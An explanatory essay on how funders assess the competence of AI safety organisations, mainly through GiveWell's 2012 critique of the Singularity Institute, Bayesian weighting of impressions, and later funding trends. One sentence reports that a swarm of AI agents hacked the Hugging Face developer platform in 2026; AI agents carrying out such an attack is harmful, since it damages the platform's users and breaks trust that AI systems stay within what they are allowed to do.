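# How funders should judge the competence of AI safety organisations whose missions have no precedent

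## Why an unprecedented mission is hard to assess

AI safety organisations are charities, research institutes and companies that try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of them depend on grants. Donors choosing between them cannot look at past successes, as donors to a vaccination programme can, because nobody has yet done what these organisations propose to do. Donors can instead examine what the people in each organisation have achieved so far, how they reason, whether they welcome outside tests, and whether they seem able to run the organisation.

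The best documented case is the Singularity Institute (SI), a small American charity that wanted to work out how to make a machine far more intelligent than humans pursue goals that humans could live with. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. People repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess SI, and GiveWell declined to recommend it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained that he had to weigh the general competence and "intangibles" of SI's people heavily, because SI was not repeating something that had worked before.

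GiveWell had by then started GiveWell Labs, a project open to giving opportunities of any kind. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) grew out of that project and a partnership with the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began to fund MIRI in 2016, four years after GiveWell turned the organisation down under its earlier name, SI. MIRI now also campaigns in public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from September 2026, it will hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people pledge to come.

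Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors gave about $9 million in 2017; 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders whose combined funding is roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

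Those totals are rough. Some funders give to one another, so part of the money is counted twice, and the bulletin's figure of $409 million for Coefficient's 2025 giving uses a broader definition than Coefficient's own. The least certain of the large figures is the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its grants in this area. The $1 billion it pledged in March covers all its causes (Fortune, 2026). More money is probably coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut, as KSL reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees, though, cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, not money, and people who can tell a good organisation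 from a bad one are scarce.

### How GiveWell assesses a proven programme

GiveWell usually starts with a programme and then looks for a charity to carry it out, as its *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2025) explains. In its first searches, GiveWell invited charities to prove their impact with their own data, and hardly any could. GiveWell's *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* (2012) explains that sound evidence of this kind is expensive and difficult to collect, and that a study good enough to trust usually interests the whole field and so appears in the academic literature. GiveWell therefore looks there for evidence that, for example, insecticide-treated bed nets save lives. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* estimates that nets reduce malaria deaths among their users by about 40 to 55%, depending on the place.

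The charity then has to show only that it delivers nets properly, not that nets work, and GiveWell asks for monitoring data to check this. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a review of the best known net charity, uses those data to calculate the cost per result. A net costs roughly $4 to $6 to buy and distribute, and averting one death costs about $3,000 to $8,000. GiveWell expected a $7.2 million grant in Guinea in 2020 to provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives.

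The last question is what an additional dollar would buy, known as room for more funding. By 2012 GiveWell often asked this first, because other donors had already paid for many of the most convincing programmes. It has more than once withdrawn a recommendation because a charity had raised all it could use.

One of GiveWell's calculations, for a net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, illustrates how little the organisation matters once the programme is proven. GiveWell reduced the estimated benefit by 25% for factors specific to the grantee. The plausible range was from nothing to 50%, so even the most pessimistic view of the grantee would only have halved the benefit. After taking off 4% for the chance that GiveWell's money would displace another funder's, it estimated a cost of $3,700 per life saved. When GiveWell explained another recent grant in the country,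 it named three central questions, none of them about the people running the charity: how well nets prevent malaria, how many local children catch it and die, and how long a net goes on protecting.

GiveWell also wants its top charities to offer a high likelihood of significant impact rather than a lower likelihood of enormous impact. Almost every AI safety organisation fails that test by its nature. GiveWell concedes that its criteria may exclude better opportunities than the ones it recommends, and Coefficient was built to look for them. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the early interest in AI rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

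### What an AI safety organisation cannot supply

Funders can judge an AI safety organisation on some of the same kinds of information that GiveWell uses, such as the organisation's accounts, what its staff produced last year and what it would do with another million dollars. But the organisation cannot supply trial evidence that its programme prevents the harm it targets, and without that evidence funders cannot calculate a cost per result.

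Malaria kills children every year, so researchers have been able to run trials comparing deaths in communities that received bed nets with deaths in communities that did not. GiveWell cannot observe whether a particular child in Guinea would have died without a net, but it can use the results of these trials to estimate how many deaths nets prevent. Donors to an AI safety organisation such as MIRI have no similar evidence. An AI catastrophe happens once or never, so they cannot use past cases to work out what share of catastrophes a given kind of research prevents, and they cannot compare the world with one in which MIRI did not exist. If several decades pass safely, a donor will not know whether MIRI prevented a catastrophe, somebody else did, or the danger was never great.

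Funders have to make do with intermediate results, and these arrive at very different speeds depending on the work.

Training programmes produce countable results within months. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, also runs a five-day incubator for founders, and Manifund reports that its 50 participants so far have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. That figure is quick and easy to check, but people able to raise such sums might have done so without the incubator, and the amount raised reflects only the opinion of other funders. GiveWell had the same problem assessing education charities, where a programme may raise test scores without anyone being able to say how much it improves pupils' lives.

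Model evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, also produces results within weeks or months. These results are more reliable because other researchers can rerun a test or compare a published trend with the next model. The evaluator METR publishes a graph tracking the length of tasks AI models can complete, which 80,000 Hours counts among the field's most influential work. Requests for help from outsiders are another sign of quality. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a long-standing Coefficient grantee, as one of two main organisations to analyse the breach. However, an evaluator cannot easily show that its measurements led anyone to make a safer decision.

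In policy advocacy, the cause of a result can be unclear even when its date is known, as when a bill passes or fails. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays an account by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In autumn 2026, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one representative. Years of groundwork may explain the turnout, and at least one representative had been persuaded by the book Soares wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the meeting also came just after the Hugging Face attack and a much-publicised resignation. A funder would have to guess how much of the turnout to credit to MIRI.

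Waiting for results does not always make an organisation easier to assess. Balsa Research, a small group outside AI, campaigns against the Jones Act, a law that reserves shipping between American ports for American ships. In its fundraising letter in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026), Balsa admits that about $60,000 for two teams of academics has so far produced no meaningful results. It also reports that a policy analyst it hired in Washington opened friendly conversations with the law's defenders sooner than it had expected. Opponents have been trying to repeal the act for a century without success.

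Theoretical research takes longest to assess. Mathematicians may be able to check a proof the week it appears, but they can't learn whether its assumptions fit the AI systems that eventually matter until those systems exist. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its purpose is rigorous research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. SI's original programme was also theoretical, which is part of why outsiders found it so hard to judge.

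### Where competence enters

It helps to write the expected value of a grant as a product:

value of grant = (chance that the problem is real and the approach relevant) × (chance that this team succeeds, if so) × (value of success)

A team's competence affects its chance of success if the danger is real and its approach is relevant. If a funder puts the chance of those conditions holding at 20%, and the team's chance of succeeding in that case at 5%, the grant is worth 1% of the value of success. A team twice as likely to succeed would raise that to 2%, but talent doesn't help if the approach turns out to be irrelevant. Funders can also judge the mission and the team separately in practice. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to ask how much good a project would do if well executed, and then how well these people will execute it. Karnofsky wrote that he would be extremely wary of funding an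 organisation with poor general competence even if he fully accepted its mission.

Competence and relevance are not fully separate, because an able team notices when an approach is failing and drops it, which gradually improves its odds of relevance. The product also counts failure as zero, although failure can do harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

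Dylan Matthews of Coefficient, whom the Balsa letter quotes, calculates that his part of the organisation could spend $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. He bases this on its rule that a grant must yield $1,000 of benefit for each dollar spent. Economists can debate the value of repeal using data on ships and cargoes, but the 1% has to come from somebody's opinion of the people who would do the work. In AI safety, the value of success is a guess as well.

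### Combining a base rate with an impression

How far should a funder trust such an opinion? GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) starts from restaurants. One has three reviews averaging five stars, another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75, and most people would sensibly choose the second. Three reviews are thin evidence, and most restaurants do not deserve five stars. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the algebra for GiveWell. If both the prior expectation and the error in the new evidence follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its spread). Rearranged, that is

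estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] (x − m)

where m is the average among comparable organisations, s is the spread among them, x is the funder's impression of this one, and e is the typical error of such impressions. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the gap between average and impression that the funder should believe.

Suppose a funder scores competence from 0 to 100, and comparable organisations average 40 with a standard deviation of 10. A new team scores 80, but scores based on a few meetings are typically wrong by 20. The funder should therefore move only a fraction of the way from 40 to 80. That fraction is the variance among organisations divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error, or 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, which gives an estimate of 48. If the same team scored 80 on better evidence, with a typical error of 10, the fraction would rise to 0.5 and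 the estimate to 60. A team that scored 65 on the better evidence would have an estimate of 52.5, which is higher than the 48 for the team that the funder knows only from meetings.

Funders can also reduce the error by examining a charity from as many angles as possible, as GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011) recommends. Independent estimates that agree are more reliable together than any one alone. Four independent impressions of 80, each with an error of 20, are as reliable as one with an error of 10. Independence is a strict condition, though, and four references from people who all trained together are probably little more informative than one.

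The base rate matters at least as much as the impression. With an error of 20, four-fifths of the weight falls on m. If the funder decides that comparable organisations average 20 and not 40, the estimate drops from 48 to 32, twice as much as the excellent impression had raised it. It is also hard to say which organisations are comparable to SI. A university department, a software start-up and a campaigning charity would each give a different m. GiveWell admitted to the same uncertainty even about a deworming charity, a more ordinary case. Karnofsky added that people tend to draw the comparison group from organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones, so their m is too high.

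GiveWell also used the formula to challenge a common argument for funding SI, that the stakes are so great that even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation. If m is 0, s is 1 and the error of a claim is as large as the claim itself, X, then the estimate is X / (X² + 1), which peaks at one half when X is 1 and shrinks as X grows beyond that. In the comments under the later post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a bell curve makes results far above the average so improbable that no evidence could convince someone using it that smallpox vaccination did as much good as it did. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the curve's upper tail was too thin. Karnofsky conceded that a plain bell curve does not fit lives saved, but he defended a skewed version and maintained that the broad conclusion still held.

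Shulman's objection is strong when the formula is applied to the value of success, which can differ between projects by factors of thousands. It is weaker for a competence score that runs from 0 to 100, so the formula is safer to use there. Even then, the formula assumes that organisations cluster around an average. A funder who thinks a few teams are vastly better than the rest will want a larger s and will trust a strong impression more.

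Funders and their critics hold four views on how to judge these organisations' competence. Some think an organisation must first have achievements that people who do not share its beliefs would recognise. Others think funders should back able people before there are results, and accept that many of the bets will fail. A third group wants experts to judge the work itself, regardless of its authors' standing. A fourth wants organisations to commit in advance to results that can be checked, and would make further funding depend on them.

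## The view that an organisation must first prove itself to outsiders

In a detailed 2012 post on SI, Karnofsky argued that an organisation should prove itself before it gets money. He published the post on Less Wrong, a discussion site that SI had founded. He used only public information and spoke for himself, although his colleagues at GiveWell agreed that GiveWell should not recommend SI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become SI's executive director six months earlier, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons SI had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this candour in SI's favour, and he later changed his mind about parts of his assessment.

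GiveWell had been getting questions about SI for at least two years. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) drew its knowledge of SI only from two blogs and a conversation with SI's president, Michael Vassar. In early 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran SI's visiting fellows programme, and others. In his notes, Karnofsky (2011) accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, but he doubted that SI had the right team or the right approach. He would wait for "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people try to do and few manage.

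Muehlhauser later complained that Murray's answers had represented SI poorly. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had put him in touch with Murray, and that Vassar and SI's chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had corrected the notes before he published them.

### Why Karnofsky judged the people

With no trials to go on, Karnofsky looked for other signs that SI's staff could achieve their goals. He knew this might look personal. GiveWell had usually avoided that problem by applying standard criteria and putting more work into the charities it recommended than into those it rejected. He went ahead because his opinion of SI's staff was a large part of why he turned SI down, and he wanted readers to see his actual reasons.

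Karnofsky's refusal came from his objections to this particular organisation, not from a fixed demand for proof. That summer GiveWell was considering whether to relax its requirement that a charity be "proven cost-effective". In a paper for its August board meeting, GiveWell (2012) explained that it did not expect to find enough outstanding charities if it kept the requirement. Karnofsky also thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause.

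Karnofsky objected partly to SI's plan to develop a theory of how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one with goals that humans could live with. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the finished theory, he put the chance of catastrophe from switching on the machine above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought it more than 90% likely that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant as AI developed. He complained that SI had ignored "tool" AI, which gives people answers and leaves them to act. He believed it was much safer than AI that acts by itself. Yudkowsky answered that tools have hidden dangers too, and that making them safe takes the same kind of expert.

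A donor who shares these doubts has little reason to look at SI's staff, so Karnofsky's six complaints about the organisation matter more to donors who think the plan might work.

### Public arguments and endorsements

Karnofsky began with the quality of SI's arguments. He had read a very large part of what SI had published, including most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and had found no clear answer to his objections. He treated this as evidence about SI's competence because SI wanted to make people aware of the dangers of AI, so explaining them clearly was part of its job. A donor with no training in AI could judge whether it did this well.

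In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed in part. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson but could not work out what Yudkowsky's points were. But Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky underestimated how many objections SI had to answer. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected humans to merge with AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that value complexity, and each considered his own solution obvious. Answering hundreds of such proposals precisely takes money and able people willing to work for a charity's salary. Muehlhauser also argued that the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky, had drawn more attention to AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would.

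The novel's popularity is a fair defence of SI's publicity, but it does not answer the complaint about clarity. By Muehlhauser's own account, newcomers who wanted the basics in plain language before September 2011 had only the Sequences, which run to more than a million words, and one academic book chapter. Still, clear writing is better evidence of skill at campaigning than at mathematics, and SI wanted to do both.

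Donors who cannot judge AI theory can ask what impressive people think of it. Karnofsky reasoned that if SI had argued such important claims well, it should have won better endorsements. Famous people spoke at SI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, but few explicitly supported its mission or its ability to carry it out. Supporters pointed to Kurzweil and to the investor Peter Thiel, who had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 SI raised in the year before the interview. Karnofsky had watched both men speak and thought they disagreed with SI. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky would have changed his view somewhat if they had clearly and publicly supported SI's specific arguments.

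Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a better example. SI told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas and had found none. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind, and they spoke in May 2011. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn said that he knew only a limited amount about SI's research. He also said that SI's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem, so he was endorsing its warning more than its ability to do anything about it.

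Karnofsky was not persuaded. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes him attributing their disagreements more to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use AI than to computer science. An eminent programmer's support would not have settled those disagreements.

Muehlhauser conceded that SI lacked impressive endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get them. He was more encouraged by the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose latest edition discussed AI risk for several pages and covered work by people associated with SI. If SI had not tried hard to get endorsements, a donor can learn little about expert opinion from their absence. But Karnofsky had told SI in early 2011 that endorsements would help its case, and more than a year later it was only starting to look for them.

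### Tests that SI did not take

A business that makes something useless loses its customers, but a charity that does so can go on for years, because the people who pay for its work are usually not the people it serves. Karnofsky considered this lack of feedback loops one of the main obstacles to doing good through a charity, and he liked to see charities create their own. He complained that SI had passed up chances to test itself. Its goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. SI also seemed to him more interested in people drawn to its ideas than in its critics.

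He proposed two tests. SI could win endorsements from impressive people who were not yet on its side, or it could develop harmless inventions that outsiders would recognise as valuable, preferably ones that would sell. In the interview Karnofsky had suggested speech recognition and translation software. He thought people with rare insight into AI should be able to turn some of it into results that strangers could recognise, and that trying would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions, though he did not think SI's mission required products or patents.

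SI's staff told him in 2011 that publishing advances in AI could be dangerous, because someone else might use them to build an unsafe machine first. They also blamed their thin record on changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been developing a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed people, but he dropped it when he decided it solved the wrong problem. A year later Muehlhauser argued that commercial products would mostly distract SI from its mission. He agreed that SI should test itself wherever it could, but thought this particularly hard for an organisation forecasting 30 years ahead.

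Muehlhauser then gave an example that weakened this excuse. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, studied the same distant questions, yet it had many peer-reviewed publications and its director, Nick Bostrom, had won major awards. SI could submit its work to peer review without waiting 30 years, and it had begun to do so. Muehlhauser expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. SI had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain its main technical idea, a theory of how to make decisions, for a leading philosophy journal.

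In July 2012 Muehlhauser also publicly reviewed SI's progress on each goal in its strategic plan. He reported a working donor database and a better conference, but little progress on estimating the level of AI risk. The plan set no dates, so he compared progress with what he remembered hoping to finish by the end of the year.

A young group's lack of impressive achievements is weak evidence against its ability, even though an achievement would be strong evidence for it. Suppose that one small research group in ten is exceptional, and that within a few years half of the exceptional groups, but only one in twenty of the others, produce something that outsiders find impressive. The probability that a group that has done so is exceptional is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. For a group that has not, the probability falls only from 10% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855), or about 6%.

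SI, however, had existed for more than a decade. If 90% of exceptional groups and 10% of the others produce something impressive in that time, a group with nothing to show has only about a 1% chance of being exceptional. These figures assume that every group tries. SI had mostly not tried to impress outsiders, so the calculation underrates its talent, but Karnofsky was complaining about exactly that failure to try.

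### The claim to superior rationality

SI's staff and supporters often implied that they reasoned better than other people, and SI was setting up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), to teach others to reason better. Karnofsky knew of no compelling evidence that they were unusually rational. He enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he thought a person could write enjoyable and accurate essays about rationality without being especially rational, just as a person could write them about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He would have considered successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or the accumulation of wealth and power better evidence.

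Karnofsky worried that people who think they reason better than their critics can blame every disagreement on the critics, which leaves them no reason to improve their arguments. They may hire only people who share their assumptions and take only those people's feedback seriously. They may also place too much confidence in untested theories. He thought that several of these problems were already occurring at SI.

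Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky misunderstood what psychologists mean by rationality. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich for the finding that rationality predicts success in life only weakly. He still thought SI's people were more rational than most. But he admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that SI's leaders had many times been irrational in how they ran the organisation.

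Karnofsky answered that rationality is a strong predictor of success among people as privileged as SI's staff and supporters. Muehlhauser responded that the studies finding a weak link between the two had looked at privileged Westerners. A commenter suggested that both could be right, because psychologists' tests mostly measure whether people avoid obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate, while Karnofsky may have had in mind the more practical mistakes that ruin projects.

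Muehlhauser's defence also weakens the case for donating to SI. If rationality does little to make people successful, then SI's rationality, even if real, gave donors little reason to expect SI to succeed. He could not consistently excuse SI's lack of achievements on those grounds and also present its staff's reasoning as a major qualification for an extremely hard task. The staff were also judging themselves, and psychologists have found ways to test such self-assessments.

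### Work that did not match the goal

SI's goal was to build a Friendly AI, or to develop the theory that would let others build one. SI seemed to Karnofsky to spend most of its time on other things. The core staff wrote posts for Less Wrong and ran rationality training, Yudkowsky was working on popular books, and SI published few papers for the size of its staff.

The 2011 interview supports this description. SI's fellows were working on decision theory and models of friendliness, but also on what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's chances of colonising the stars. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. SI's staff told Karnofsky that the panel would demonstrate their general competence, so it was an attempt at the sort of test he wanted, but it would also have taken SI even further from AI.

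Karnofsky considered whether SI could justify spreading rationality as a way to win better support for its mission later. If that was the aim, he argued, it was even more important for SI to find out whether its own views really came from superior rationality.

Muehlhauser thought this complaint was easy to answer. Research on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. SI had neither, so it had concentrated on building a community that could supply both. He was now trying to turn SI into a research institute and leave the rationality training to CFAR.

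The plan was coherent, but it meant donors would wait even longer for results. A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply asked how he could know that his money would not fund endless movement-building. Another answered that SI was partly trying to persuade people not to build dangerous AI, so a larger movement was itself a form of progress. Muehlhauser could name one promising case, Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google who had become a supporter. Donors could check whether a researcher had changed his mind, but not whether this would make any eventual machine safer.

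### The theft

In 2009 thieves took $118,803 from SI, or 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought that such a large theft from such a small organisation represented a major failure of hiring, internal controls, or both. He also complained that SI had never given a satisfactory public explanation. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts the 2024 expenses of MIRI, as SI is now called, at $6.51 million, and 22% of that would be about $1.4 million.

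In a comment beneath Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser acknowledged that SI had watched its funds so little that nobody noticed two former employees had stolen money until it was gone, and that SI had ignored its accountant's recommendations. By July 2012, according to Muehlhauser, SI had won judgments requiring the two to repay all of the money and had recovered several thousand dollars. SI had also merged its bank accounts, which at least three members of staff and an independent treasurer now checked regularly.

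An outsider who reviewed SI's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 was more favourable. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) notes the theft, but also a surplus in every year except 2008, falling pay for senior staff, and a conference that had begun to make money. The reviewer's main concerns were SI's dependence on a few large donors and reserves too small to cover a year's work. He had expected SI to be losing money, but after his review he decided to donate more than he had pledged. He acknowledged the limits of tax documents as evidence and suggested finding ways to check the value of SI's research.

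Commenters on the examination differed on how much a theft of money should affect a donor's opinion of the research. One argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, so an organisation that might one day hold dangerous AI designs needed far better security. Another agreed that one failure of controls makes future failures more likely, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's AI research was separate from SI's other activities. People more often accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive about that research than of being careless.

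Donors who penalise a charity for reporting a theft may encourage others to hide theirs. Muehlhauser knew of a charity that had lost more than SI did and told nobody. According to Yudkowsky, SI's board expected donors to react badly but reported the theft anyway, partly because it felt it owed them honesty. A funder who counts the theft against SI should therefore give it credit for the disclosure, because otherwise charities that hide their losses will look better.

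However honest SI was, no accountant had ever audited its books. California required an audit only of charities that raised at least $2 million a year. Muehlhauser planned to get an audit, but said that SI first needed donations to pay for a bookkeeper.

### Which charities to compare SI with

Muehlhauser thought SI needed to be a better choice than the alternatives for someone worried about AI, which he considered the most important threat to human survival. He named SI and the Future of Humanity Institute as the two organisations working most directly on that threat. The Oxford institute published more and had more prestige, while SI was freer to hire people without standard credentials and to do odd things that worked, such as attracting young mathematicians with a Harry Potter novel. Bostrom also thought the two organisations complemented each other.

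Karnofsky rejected such a short list. He wanted to compare SI's overall impressiveness with that of every organisation that asks for donations, and he did not accept that preventing extinction outweighs all other ways of doing good. He also thought that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. If SI had promised only to develop a theory of safe goals, it could have said who else was working on one and what it would deliver by when, and critics could have examined the results. But Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were now describing a much broader mission, to reduce the risk from AI by whatever means seemed best, which left donors with little to check except the quality of the people. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, the novel and the Summit as evidence of that quality, but Karnofsky, who had enjoyed all three, did not think they were enough.

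Wei Dai, a contributor to Less Wrong, asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would qualify for so broad a mission. He also asked how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if a large share of SI's donors saved their money instead of giving it. The challenge was fair because a standard that no organisation can meet would leave the problem without funding.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were partly answering different questions. Estimating how competent SI is requires a large comparison group, because two organisations are far too few to give a base rate, but a funder deciding where to send money needs to compare only the available options. GiveWell had a great many, since it could recommend any charity. A donor committed to AI risk had few, though one was to keep the money until a better organisation came along.

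### Whether high stakes can make up for a weak organisation

Some of SI's supporters told Karnofsky that weak arguments and unremarkable staff did not matter much when the stakes were so high. GiveWell had already used its formula against this argument, which Karnofsky called a form of Pascal's Mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the loss, and anyone who accepts this reasoning can be robbed by whoever promises the most.

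SI's leaders rejected the argument too. Staff at the 2011 interview told Karnofsky that others might use it on SI's behalf but that SI did not. Muehlhauser wrote that SI thought the probability of a large impact was more than tiny. This stronger claim makes competence important again, because a donor cannot believe SI has a substantial chance of success without believing its people are competent.

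Enormous stakes can justify spending money on a problem, but they do not help a donor choose between a weak organisation and a strong one. Carl Shulman, who thought Karnofsky too sceptical of very large payoffs, pointed out that projects to prevent extinction also compete with one another. Suppose that SI has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and that another group has a one in 100,000 chance with the same money. A donation to the other group is then worth ten times as much, however valuable it is to prevent the catastrophe.

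Large stakes also magnify harm. Karnofsky thought that SI would probably not affect the risk of extinction, but that if it did, it would increase the risk. If a group has two chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe and three in a million of causing one, a donation to it does more harm than good on average, and the expected loss grows with the size of the catastrophe.

### Whether withholding money helps

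Karnofsky declined to recommend SI, and he also thought that, given its finances at the time, withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating would, although he did not want to leave it with nothing. His main argument was that losing donors gives an organisation a strong reason to improve, which it lacks if they give regardless of its performance. He suggested that people who cared about extinction risks put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor recommends a charity, and make clear what kind of organisation the money was for.

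Muehlhauser objected that the charity running such a fund does not have to follow the donor's wishes, but after looking into it he agreed that the large providers were unlikely to refuse. Some of SI's supporters did not want to wait, and beneath Muehlhauser's reply one announced a gift of $3,000 and another a gift of $1,100.

Muehlhauser made a more serious objection, that reform costs money and donors find it dull. He and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about how much SI's reforms had cost so far. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that SI could not have made its recent improvements with the funding it had in earlier years. Muehlhauser answered that many of them had cost very little, including the donor database, the strategic plan, the monthly progress reports and closer attention to the bank accounts. He had written the list of SI's research problems in 16 hours. Several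 changes came straight from a Dummies guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned SI's advisers, most told him that nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice. He concluded that the barrier had been a lack of general rationality, not a lack of money.

Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said SI had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it, and that it could afford to take a chance on him. Muehlhauser had arrived as an intern in April 2011, with no management experience, and was in charge by November. Another commenter, who had watched several charities grow, thought SI's slow start was quite normal.

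The dates partly support Yudkowsky. SI's reforms were well under way before Karnofsky published his criticism, and donors were still giving at the time. But donors had given for about ten years while SI lacked a strategic plan and kept poor accounts, so steady funding had not been enough to bring about reform. Karnofsky's interview in early 2011 may have added pressure, although Muehlhauser did not mention it as a cause.

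Muehlhauser also argued that reforming SI would probably be easier than starting a new organisation. SI had already gathered donors and talented people, and it had learned how to run an organisation whose mission sounds like science fiction. He admitted that it also had a bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have. He called it a joy to set up CFAR that summer with the right processes from the beginning, whereas at SI he kept finding holes that earlier managers had left.

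Whether a donor should have waited depends on the number that Wei Dai asked for. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an organisation three times as effective as SI will appear within five years. A donor who waits can fund that organisation if it appears and SI if it does not, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 times as much as giving to SI now, unless the delay itself reduces the value of the donation. Waiting is better as long as that reduction is less than about 37%. But if all of SI's donors wait, SI may close. Waiting would then be worth only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 times as much as giving now, because donors could no longer fund SI if nothing better appeared. Karnofsky's advice therefore works better if only some of SI's donors follow it, which fits his view that SI should keep some funding.

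Donors could also have paid for particular reforms. Muehlhauser invited anyone seriously worried about SI's accounts to earmark a gift for a bookkeeper and an audit, and promised to ensure that SI spent it only on those. Such a gift would have answered his objection that reform costs money, and it would not have rewarded SI for work the donor doubted. It would have achieved less if SI had already planned to pay for the audit, because SI could then have spent the money it saved however it liked.

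## The view that funders should back able people before results exist

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described himself as an advocate of funding work on AI risk, four years after declining to recommend SI. He explained why at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. His main reason was that he had misread the silence of experts.

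Karnofsky had held SI's lack of expert endorsements against it since he first met its supporters in 2007. He assumed that any important subject has a community of experts, and that the experts on this one had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 his best guess was that the unstated counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents.

He began to doubt this in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks SI described, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, but they did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book whose message was close to SI's. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew praise from public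 figures, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's leading textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

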